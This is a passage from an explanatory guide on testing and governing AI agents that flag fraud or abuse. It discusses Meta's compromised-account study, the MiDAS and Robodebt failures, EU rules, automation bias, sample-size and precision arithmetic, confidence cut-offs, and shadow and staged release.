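3. A separate program applies rules that it has learned from cases labelled by experts. It combines them with the other evidence to estimate the probability that someone has taken over the account, and decides.

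Palma and colleagues compared three ways of deciding 397 hard cases, using experts' decisions as the right answers. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were rightly flagged. (Part of the paper gives the number of compromised accounts as 60, but its error counts fit 50, the figure used here.)

| Who decides | Compromised accounts caught, out of 50 | Other accounts wrongly flagged, out of 347 | Precision |
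|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 46 | 138 (40%) | 25% |
| The program, using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 (12%) | 45% |
| Trained human reviewers | 26 | 25 (7%) | 51% |

Taking the decision away from the agent prevented 97 false alarms but meant missing 13 more compromised accounts. More than half of the accounts the program flagged still weren't compromised. Of its 41 false alarms, 32 showed signs of an ordinary change, such as a business advertising in a new language or country. The rate of false alarms across all accounts should be lower, because these were the hard cases.

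The agent's precision depended heavily on the choice of test cases. On another set, in which about 70% of the accounts were compromised, its precision was 81%. A buyer who saw only that figure would not have known that three quarters of the agent's flags were wrong on the hard cases.

Meta uses several safeguards. It instructs the agent to assume that an account isn't compromised unless the evidence is strong. The program can flag an account only if the probability reaches a set minimum, which reduced false alarms. Meta also monitors how often each rule is right. Palma and colleagues report that another safeguard, meant to settle contradictory evidence, made no difference in the tests.

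People review the decision only for some managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business. These accounts presumably belong to larger advertisers. A small shop that gets all its customers through one account could suffer more from a mistake, but nobody at Meta would check the decision first. The marketplace should assign reviewers by how much the user could lose, even when the user brings in little revenue.

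The study measures agreement with experts. It doesn't show how long wrongly flagged businesses lost access to their accounts or how many complained, so it can't establish that the safeguards are sufficient.

### Two systems that accused people wrongly

Two well-documented failures of automated enforcement came from ordinary software with fixed rules rather than from AI agents, but an agent that followed the same rules could do the same damage.

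Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The software used logic trees, or fixed chains of questions and answers, according to a court's description summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that MiDAS sent questionnaires to people's online benefit accounts, including accounts they had stopped using. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system classified them by default as having deliberately misled the agency.

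One of those people was Grant Bauserman, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In December 2014, the agency told Bauserman to pay $19,910. He appealed in time, but six months later the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015, it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned the money.

Later reviews found that such mistakes were common. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state found 93% of those it rechecked to be wrong. The agency eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that a system is accurate,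 because some people never hear about the decision and others give up.

In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement to compensate about 3,000 people, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it claimed $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

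Robodebt relied on income averaging. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the scheme took a total from tax records and spread it evenly across fortnights. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging would show $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing.

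The Robodebt Royal Commission's public inquiry report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, didn't produce accurate results. The practice was also unlawful. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that officials had raised the need to change the law in early 2015, but the proposal that later went to ministers was misleading. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, a financial regulator.

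Averaging also caused many of the mistakes in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a group of cases in which staff played some part. The agency had averaged people's quarterly wages in 72% of the decisions it later reversed.

The most important missing check was to compare a sample of the systems' findings with people's actual weekly or fortnightly earnings before sending any bills. Michigan also needed to confirm that people had received its questions, and Australia needed to settle whether its method was legal. An agent that averaged incomes exactly as instructed could have scored 100% on a benchmark built from either procedure.

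### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company may automate these decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

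Closing the account of someone who sells for a living would probably count as a serious effect, while a warning probably wouldn't. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve everything, because European regulators expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation that staff almost always follow. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the current text.

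**Complaints and error rates.** Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a user for posting illegal content or breaking its terms must give specific reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it can't resolve them by automation alone. Its public reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and reporting duties.

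**High-risk uses.** The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for certain uses of AI, including decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. Developers must state how accurate these systems are and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to do so. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

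The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include judging referral abuse, and its entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme might also have fallen outside the Act, even though the list covers attempts to reclaim public benefits, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises US banks to test a model before using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should apply the same principles to products they buy from vendors.

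However, the guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, so banks have to choose their own controls for agents. The OCC, one of the other agencies, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on such systems. Examiners have begun asking about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

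The marketplace could follow the bank guidance voluntarily. Comparing decisions with real outcomes would have exposed the averaging errors in Michigan and Australia.

### Whether a human reviewer solves the problem

Many of these rules depend on people noticing a machine's mistakes, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

The Michigan agency's decisions were often wrong even when staff had some involvement. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 such cases and reversed 47.5% of them. The error rate reported for fully automatic decisions was much higher, at 93%, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

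*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly how a machine's advice affects people. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

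Whether people see an AI's advice before or after forming their own view also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

Neither experiment involved fraud reviewers or agents, so the marketplace should measure how well its own staff catch mistakes. It could put cases with known wrong recommendations among the ordinary ones, without saying which they are, and count how many the reviewers correct. If *w* is the number of innocent accounts that the agent recommends closing each month and *c* is the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct, then:

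innocent accounts closed = *w* × (1 − *c*)

If the agent wrongly recommended 20 closures and reviewers corrected 45% of them, 11 innocent users would lose their accounts. To stay within the limit of two, reviewers would have to correct 90%. They would probably correct more of them if they looked at the evidence and recorded their own decision before seeing the agent's, but this takes longer than approving a recommendation and would use up much of the time the agent saves.

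### The case for automation

A fair comparison should also count the mistakes people make on their own. Meta's trained reviewers missed 24 of the 50 compromised accounts, and about half of the accounts they flagged weren't compromised. Palma and colleagues found no significant difference between their system and the reviewers on a measure that combines both kinds of errors. A company that demands perfection from an agent but has never measured its staff's errors may reject an agent that performs better than its staff.

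Delay also harms people, because a criminal can keep spending a business's money while its hijacked account waits for a reviewer. Meta's agent took 175 seconds on average to review an account, whereas Bauserman waited nearly ten months for his agency to correct its mistake.

People are also inconsistent. Palma and colleagues note that reviewers who see the same contradictory evidence often disagree, so the outcome for a user may depend on who reviews the case. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer for the same evidence, and once someone finds a faulty rule, the company can correct it for everyone. Agents are less consistent, which is a good reason to let a simpler program make the final decision, as Meta does. But consistency only helps if someone looks for faulty rules, because otherwise the program keeps applying them, as MiDAS did to tens of thousands of people.

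These arguments are strongest for actions that are urgent and easy to reverse. Holding a reward for a week stops the money from leaving while someone checks, and an innocent user gets the reward a few days late. Closing an account is rarely as urgent, because the marketplace can usually prevent further losses with a hold.

### How the marketplace could divide the decisions

The marketplace could therefore let the agent send warnings and hold rewards once it has shown that it stays within those limits. The agent could also release holds on its own, since the marketplace would bear most of the cost of a mistake. Staff would decide whether to cancel rewards or close accounts, using the evidence that the agent collected. For closures, the marketplace could require these steps:

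1. **Tell the user first.** The message should go through a channel the user still reads, and state what the marketplace found and which rule it thinks the user broke. Silence shouldn't count as evidence of guilt.
2. **Give the user time to reply.** The marketplace can hold rewards in the meantime.
3. **Have a person decide.** That person should see the evidence and the user's reply before the agent's recommendation, and should have the authority to reject it.
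4. **Offer an appeal to someone else.** This should be a person who had no part in the first decision.
5. **Delay permanent penalties until the appeal ends.** Michigan adopted a similar rule for debts, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

The marketplace should also have staff regularly recheck a random sample of penalties that nobody appealed. Otherwise, it would know only about the mistakes that users had the time and confidence to challenge.

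## Test the agent on the organisation's own cases

The marketplace has set limits on how many innocent users it may act against, but 200 benchmark tasks are too few to show whether the agent stays within those limits. The marketplace needs a test made from its own reviews to find out. Few companies have a test built from their own cases. Of the five teams that described building one to Pan and colleagues, four used existing material such as logs and support tickets, and two spent months collecting and labelling data.

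The marketplace could build and run its test in this order:

1. **Draw recent cases at random**, from the period since the SOP last changed.
2. **Add rare and serious cases**, such as accounts with links to known abusers.
3. **Have two experts decide each case separately.** Neither should see the agent's answer or the original decision.
4. **Settle their disagreements**, and keep the original labels.
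5. **Record where the written rule is unclear.**
6. **Freeze the agent**, including its model version, instructions, tools and harness.
7. **Run every case several times.**
8. **Reweight the results** to match the real mix of cases.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of 1,000 accounts resembles the agent's ordinary work, but only about 20 of them would be abusive. If the agent caught 19 of those, it could plausibly catch anywhere from 76% to 99% of abusive accounts in general.

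The marketplace can find more abusive accounts by sampling more heavily where abuse is likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Existing safety software gives each item a risk score. A higher score raises the item's chance of selection, but the score is never used to decide whether the item breaks a rule. For the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

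Past penalties are a poor source of extra test cases because they leave out every abuser staff missed. Meta's trained reviewers missed nearly half of the compromised accounts in their hard cases.

Extra risky cases distort the average, so each case needs a weight equal to the number of real cases it represents:

weight = 1 ÷ chance of selection

Suppose 2,000 of the month's accounts have links to suspected accounts and 18,000 don't, and the marketplace samples 1,000 from each group. Each linked account in the sample then represents 2 of the month's accounts, and each of the others represents 18. If the agent is right on 90% of the linked accounts and 99% of the others, its plain average is 94.5%. Weighted by each group's share of the month's accounts, its accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 99%, or 98.1%.

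Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise, because a few cases with large weights can dominate it. A standard approximation is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

By this measure, the marketplace's 2,000 accounts give an estimate as precise as about 1,220 accounts drawn at random would. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderately oversampling risky items narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Oversampling them very heavily made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did, even though a fifth of the sampled items broke the rules.

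Staff may also want to pick some cases by hand, such as a wrongful closure that the marketplace reversed on appeal. The chance of selecting these cases is unknown, so they have no correct weight, and the marketplace should report their results separately.

### Labelling the cases

Experts may disagree more often than a company expects. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged 120 τ²-Bench conversations without knowing which model was involved or what any automatic grader had decided. They agreed in 65% of the conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after a further round.

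Even 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed by chance on about 63% of the conversations. Chance agreement is even higher when abuse is rare. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 2% of the marketplace's accounts as abusive would agree on 96% of all accounts, nearly always that the account was innocent, so even 97% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.23.

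In that study, people met to resolve the disagreements and wrote down a reason for each final label. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which a senior expert decides. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team takes this as a sign that the standard is ambiguous and revises it. A larger group of experts votes on disagreements that reflect deeper differences between reasonable people.

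The record of unclear rules might show that the marketplace's reviewers can't agree on how to treat four accounts at one address. The marketplace should then fix its SOP before blaming the agent. If reviewers still disagree about an account, the agent should pass it to staff. The marketplace should keep such accounts in the test and count any automatic penalty as an error.

Disagreement between experts also limits the score an agent can get. If two experts answer yes-or-no questions, make independent mistakes and are each right with probability *q*, they will agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 74% of the time, *q* is about 85%, so even a perfect agent would score only about 85% when graded against one of them. Using more reviewers raises this limit. At Pinterest, the majority view of three reviewers beat a single reviewer by about 3 points on F1, a measure that combines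 precision with the share of violations caught.

Wrong labels can also make an agent's correct warnings look like false alarms. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, agreement among experts checking claims was only 0.39 on a similar scale, mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the standard. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous.

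A senior reviewer at the marketplace should therefore recheck every account where the agent and the label differ, without knowing which answer came from the agent. The reviewer should also recheck a random sample of accounts where the two match, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the agent's score but not lower it.

### Freezing and running the agent

Freezing the agent lets staff know exactly what they tested. Naik and colleagues store the version of the policy with each test case and log the model, instructions and settings behind every release decision. If the marketplace's staff rewrite the agent's instructions after reading its failures, they need new cases for the next test, because they have fitted the agent to the old ones.

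If each real account will get one review, the average over repeated runs is the best estimate of the false positive rate. Staff should also list the innocent accounts that the agent flagged in some runs and cleared in others. Five runs of one account count as one case. Chatrath and colleagues apply the same principle to related cases, grouping them by customer or account when they calculate how precise a result is. The marketplace should likewise treat 40 fake accounts opened by one person as a single group.

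### How a 97% agent can be wrong about most of its flags

Suppose for now that the agent is right on 97% of abusive accounts and 97% of innocent ones. Each month, it would flag 388 of the 400 abusive accounts and 588 of the 19,600 innocent ones. Its precision would be 388 ÷ (388 + 588), or about 40%, so about three in five of the accounts it flagged would be innocent.

If *b* is the base rate, *r* is the catch rate (the share of abusive accounts that the agent flags) and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

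precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same agent would have a precision of 97% on a test with equal numbers of abusive and innocent accounts. Buyers who see a vendor's precision figure should therefore ask what share of the test accounts were abusive.

To reach 90% precision with the same catch rate, the agent could flag only about 43 innocent accounts a month, a false positive rate of about 0.22%. That is just inside the 0.25% limit for holding a reward. Catching all 400 abusers without reducing false positives would raise precision only from 39.8% to 40.5%. Rarer problems require an even lower false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

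All of this assumes that the benchmark's 97% applies equally to both kinds of account, which a single success rate can't establish. If the 200 tasks were 100 abusive and 100 innocent accounts, the agent's six mistakes could have fallen in several ways:

| Mistakes in the test | Abusers flagged each month | Innocent users flagged each month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six on abusive accounts | 376 | 0 | 100% |
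| Three on each | 388 | 588 | 40% |
| Six on innocent accounts | 400 | 1,176 | 25% |

The marketplace should ask the vendor for the two rates separately. The marketplace's own reading of the logs also suggested that the agent's true success rate was closer to 90%. If that rate applied to both groups, the agent would flag 1,960 innocent users a month, and its precision would be 16%.

Managers could also misread the number of flags. The agent would flag 976 accounts, or 4.9% of the total, although only 2% are abusive. If the marketplace knows both error rates, it can correct for this:

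true share of abuse = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here that is (4.88% − 3%) ÷ (97% − 3%), or 2%.

### How many innocent accounts the test needs

If an agent wrongly closes a share *p* of innocent accounts, the chance that it makes no such mistake on *n* independent accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. An agent that gets through 3,000 innocent accounts without an error therefore gives the marketplace 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. The 3 ÷ *n* limit for unsuccessful attacks works here too. Rearranged, it gives the number of cases needed:

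innocent cases needed, with no errors = 3 ÷ highest acceptable rate

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests and gets 299 cases for a rate of 1%. Kaur adds that the test cases must represent real ones, since even a large sample of unrepresentative cases proves little.

A 200-task benchmark is much too small for this purpose. If 100 of the tasks involved innocent accounts and the agent got them all right, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, or 588 innocent users a month.

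The table applies the rule to the limits that the marketplace set for each action.

| Action | Highest false positive rate | Innocent cases needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| Hold a reward | 0.25% | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Cancel a reward | 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Close the account | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Each failure increases the number of runs the test needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test control software, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

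A good agent can fail a test that allows no errors. If the limit on the error rate is 0.1% and the agent's true rate is half that, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 innocent accounts without an error. Allowing up to three errors in about 7,750 accounts gives the same assurance and raises the agent's chance of passing to 46%. The marketplace should choose the number of cases and the permitted errors before the test starts.

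To measure the false positive rate, experts only need to label the accounts that the agent flags, because only those can be false positives. The marketplace could run the agent on about 3,060 random accounts, of which about 3,000 would be innocent. An agent with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 62 accounts for the experts to label. Staff should mix these with accounts that the agent cleared, so that the experts can't tell which were flagged. The marketplace would still need the sample with extra risky accounts to measure the catch rate, because the abusers that the agent missed in the random sample would mostly stay unlabelled.

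### Sending uncertain cases to staff

The usual way to divide cases between an agent and staff is to set a cut-off. The agent decides a case if its confidence is at or above the cut-off, and staff decide the rest. The overall result is:

overall accuracy = share automated × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × staff accuracy on those cases

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's cut-off on 375 of their clinical audits and checked it on the other 375, assuming that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. On the first set, they looked for the cut-off that needed the least review while reaching 81%, a 5-point margin above their 76% standard. They kept that cut-off unchanged for the second set, where it passed only if the lower end of its confidence range was at least 76%.

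Across a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs passed with the margin and only 46% passed without it. The cut-off that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck, like the best of a team's many attempts in a competition.

The table shows how often some of the agents were wrong on the cases in the first set that they decided alone. The last column gives the share of the second set that people had to review.

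| Agent | Error rate, 100% automated | Error rate, most confident 50% automated | Share reviewed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.3% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.5% | 16.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 33.6% | 20.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.1% | 25.5% | 100% |

Automating only half the cases cut Sonnet 5's error rate by 11 points but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than 4. Gemini gave only five different confidence values, so there were few possible cut-offs, and none met the target without sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% accuracy with clinicians reviewing only 10.9% of cases, but it did not meet the target because its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

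These results also depend on the clinicians' accuracy. Sonnet 5 would have met the target even if they got only 68% of the reviewed cases right, while GPT-5.6 Luna would have met it only if they got at least 89% right. Staff usually receive the hardest cases, so an organisation should measure their accuracy on those cases, not their general average.

The marketplace could start by sending every flag to staff. If the agent is right on 97% of both groups, staff would review 976 accounts a month instead of 20,000. At 12 minutes each, the reviews would take about 195 hours instead of 4,000, but 12 abusive accounts would get through without review. Later, the marketplace could let the agent act on its most confident flags. Staff would still need to check some of those, because the agent can be confident and wrong. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence answers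 to experts and also check a random share of the confident ones.

### Methods that guarantee an error limit

Some published methods choose the cut-off in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed one for language models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. It starts with a set of cases whose right answers people already know. For each possible cut-off, it counts the mistakes among the cases that the model would decide, then calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible given that count. It picks the cut-off that lets the model decide the most cases while keeping this upper limit below the permitted error rate α. For a fixed cut-off that meets this condition, the guarantee is:

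P(error rate among accepted cases ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ set to 5%, the method's guarantee holds at least 95% of the time. If the model's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again. If its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide which questions a model should answer.

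The marketplace could apply the method to flags alone, where a limit of 10% on wrong flags means a precision of at least 90%. To show this for a cut-off chosen in advance, experts would have to check 29 random flags above it and find none wrong. They would need 46 flags if one was wrong and 61 if two were. Checking precision this way takes far fewer labels than proving a very low false positive rate.

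The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.** Abusers who change their behaviour break this assumption, so a guarantee based on October's accounts may not hold in December.
- **The cases are independent.** Groups of linked accounts are not.
- **The labels are right.**
- **Nobody searched for a lucky cut-off.** Trying hundreds of cut-offs on the same cases makes it likely that one will look good by chance. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version, which divides δ by the number of combinations tried. Checking the chosen cut-off on new cases is another solution.

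The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted cases. An agent could stay within a 10% limit overall while most of its flags against one group of users were wrong.

### Results for each group of users

Suppose 1,600 of the 19,600 innocent accounts belong to sellers who write in a second language, and the agent wrongly flags 2% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 32 wrong flags among second-language sellers and 18 among the rest, for an overall rate of about 0.26%. The agent would be well within the 0.5% limit for warnings, even though its rate for second-language sellers would be four times that limit.

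A random test might not expose the problem. A sample of 3,000 innocent accounts would include about 245 from this group. Even if the agent made no mistakes on those, its false positive rate for the group could be as high as 1.2%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the marketplace would need about 600 accounts from the group, so it should sample more of them and reweight the overall result.

False positive rates and catch rates are fairer comparisons between groups than precision, which differs whenever abuse is more common in one group than another. The marketplace should choose the groups before it sees the results. With 20 groups, one could easily look unusual by chance, so a bad result for one group is a reason to test more of its accounts. Naik and colleagues accept a new model as a judge only if it does no worse than the current one on high-risk types of cases. Similarly, the marketplace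 could accept an agent only if it does no worse than staff on each group of users.

### When a smaller test is enough

A small test can show that an agent is bad much more easily than it can show that an agent is safe. An agent that wrongly flags 3% of innocent accounts has only a 0.2% chance of getting 200 of them right in a row. The marketplace could therefore test every agent on 200 innocent accounts and run the 3,000-account test only on those that pass.

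A fraction of the cases may also be enough to estimate an average score. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks, using results others had published. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as type and length, then takes one from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimate was within 0.8 points of the full score.

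Random selection was a strong alternative. Its typical error on that benchmark was 3.3 points, and it beat the category method on three of the ten benchmarks. However, a fifth of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks is only ten tasks, and with so small a sample, random selection was typically wrong by about 11 points.

Asgari and colleagues also had a language model rate the tasks by difficulty and ran the hardest ones first. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with about 27 for random selection. But it gave poor estimates of overall performance, with a typical error of 25.8 points on that benchmark. The marketplace could keep a set of hard cases for improving the agent, but should estimate the agent's error rates from a separate random sample.

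### How common mistakes appear in the results

| Mistake | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Taking abusive accounts only from past penalties | The catch rate looks excellent, but staff later find abuse among accounts that the agent cleared |
| Forgetting to reweight | Far more than 2% of the test accounts are abusive, and precision is much higher than on real flags |
| Showing experts the agent's answers | Experts agree with the agent more often than with each other |
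| Using labels from before a rule change | Errors pile up on the older cases |
| Choosing and checking a cut-off on the same cases | The error rate jumps on the next set |
| Counting linked accounts or repeated runs as separate cases | The same error appears many times, and the confidence interval is suspiciously narrow |
| Dropping cases on which experts disagreed | The test has fewer hard cases than the real queue, and staff overturn more decisions than the score predicts |
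| Adding cases until the result looks good | The final sample is larger than planned, and the next batch does worse |

Some of these signs have other explanations. A higher error rate on the next set could mean that staff chose the cut-off badly or that abusers have changed their methods. Staff should read the cases the agent got wrong before deciding which it is.

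## Run the agent beside staff, release it in stages and retest it

A test on past cases shows how the marketplace's agent would have handled last month's accounts, but not what it will do when a payment system goes down or when users find out that the new reviewer is easier to fool. The marketplace can learn this gradually, first by having the agent decide live cases without putting its decisions into effect, then by letting it act on a few.

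### Shadow running

In shadow running, staff review every case as usual while the agent reviews the same cases separately. The harness records what the agent would have done but stops it from acting. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls this the most important discipline in its plan for a first agent. Shadow running reveals missing data, unreliable connections between systems, unnecessary escalations and corrections that employees make unnoticed.

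The log must contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct each decision later. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, every tool call with its result or error, and any approval or takeover by a person. The marketplace should also record the staff decision, how long it took and a copy of the account as each reviewer saw it. Without those copies, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent and the employee disagreed only because the account changed between their reviews.

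How long the agent should run beside staff depends on the action. The marketplace reviews about 19,600 innocent accounts a month, so one month provides more than the 6,000 it needs to check its limit for cancelling rewards. Checking the limit for closing accounts requires 30,000, which would take about six and a half weeks even if the agent made no mistakes. The period should also include a large promotion, because results from a quiet month don't reliably predict performance in a busy one.

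When the agent and staff disagree, a senior reviewer should settle the case blind, as in the test on past cases, and record whether the agent, the employee, an unclear rule or a faulty tool caused the disagreement. Naik and colleagues add cases that people have settled this way to the next version of their test.

Shadow running can't show how people would react to the agent's decisions, because those decisions never take effect. Users don't appeal against warnings the marketplace didn't send, abusers have no reason to change their methods, and staff can't become careless about checking recommendations they never see. Shadow running is even less useful for testing conversations, because after the first reply the customer is answering the employee, not the agent.

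### Releasing the agent in stages

The next step is to let the agent act on a small share of cases, which engineers call a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting each new version on 1% to 5% of traffic. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5% to 10% and monitoring for 24 to 48 hours. Two days would be much too short for the marketplace, because at 5% the agent would see about 67 accounts, of which one or two would be abusive.

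The marketplace should choose the accounts at random and have staff handle a comparison group in the old way over the same period. Without random assignment, one group may get harder cases, as may have happened in the live comparison by Wu and colleagues. Accounts that seem to belong to one person should all go into the same group, or an abuser with 40 accounts could compare how the two groups are handled.

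The agent should start with reversible actions, so it could issue warnings first and move on to week-long holds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside the system. The marketplace therefore needs a list of everyone affected and a way to correct the agent's mistakes, as well as an off switch.

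The same paper calls for an explicit stopping condition and a person with the authority to stop. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 accounts a month, of which 980 are innocent, and experts check every warning it sends. The marketplace's limit of 0.5% allows about five wrongful warnings a month. The marketplace could decide in advance to stop at the tenth. An agent at the limit would have a 3% chance of triggering this rule in a month, and one at three times the limit would have a 92% chance. A much worse error, such as revealing another user's address, should trigger a stop the first time it happens.

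### What each stage caught at a delivery company

In *CARE* (2026), Jiang, Lei and colleagues describe how Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, prepared its own smaller model to take over customer service from GPT-5.4. The model handles refunds, late deliveries and similar problems in seven regions. The company trained six versions between July and October 2026 and checked them in three ways:

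1. **Simulation.** The agent handled 559 test cases with a simulated customer and a simulated order system. It passed a case only if it took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the order in the right state.
2. **Inspection of full records.** A separate language model read the records of those conversations and looked for mistakes along the way, such as an unsupported claim. An independent review had to confirm each one.
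3. **Live comparison.** The new version served some customers while GPT-5.4 served others. The main measure was satisfaction, meaning the share of ratings with four or five stars.

A new version could replace the previous one only if its combined score was at least as high, the live comparison supported it and a person approved:

combined score = [simulation accuracy + (100% − share of conversations with a confirmed mistake)] ÷ 2

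| Version | Simulation accuracy | Conversations with a confirmed mistake | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | 96.1 | – |

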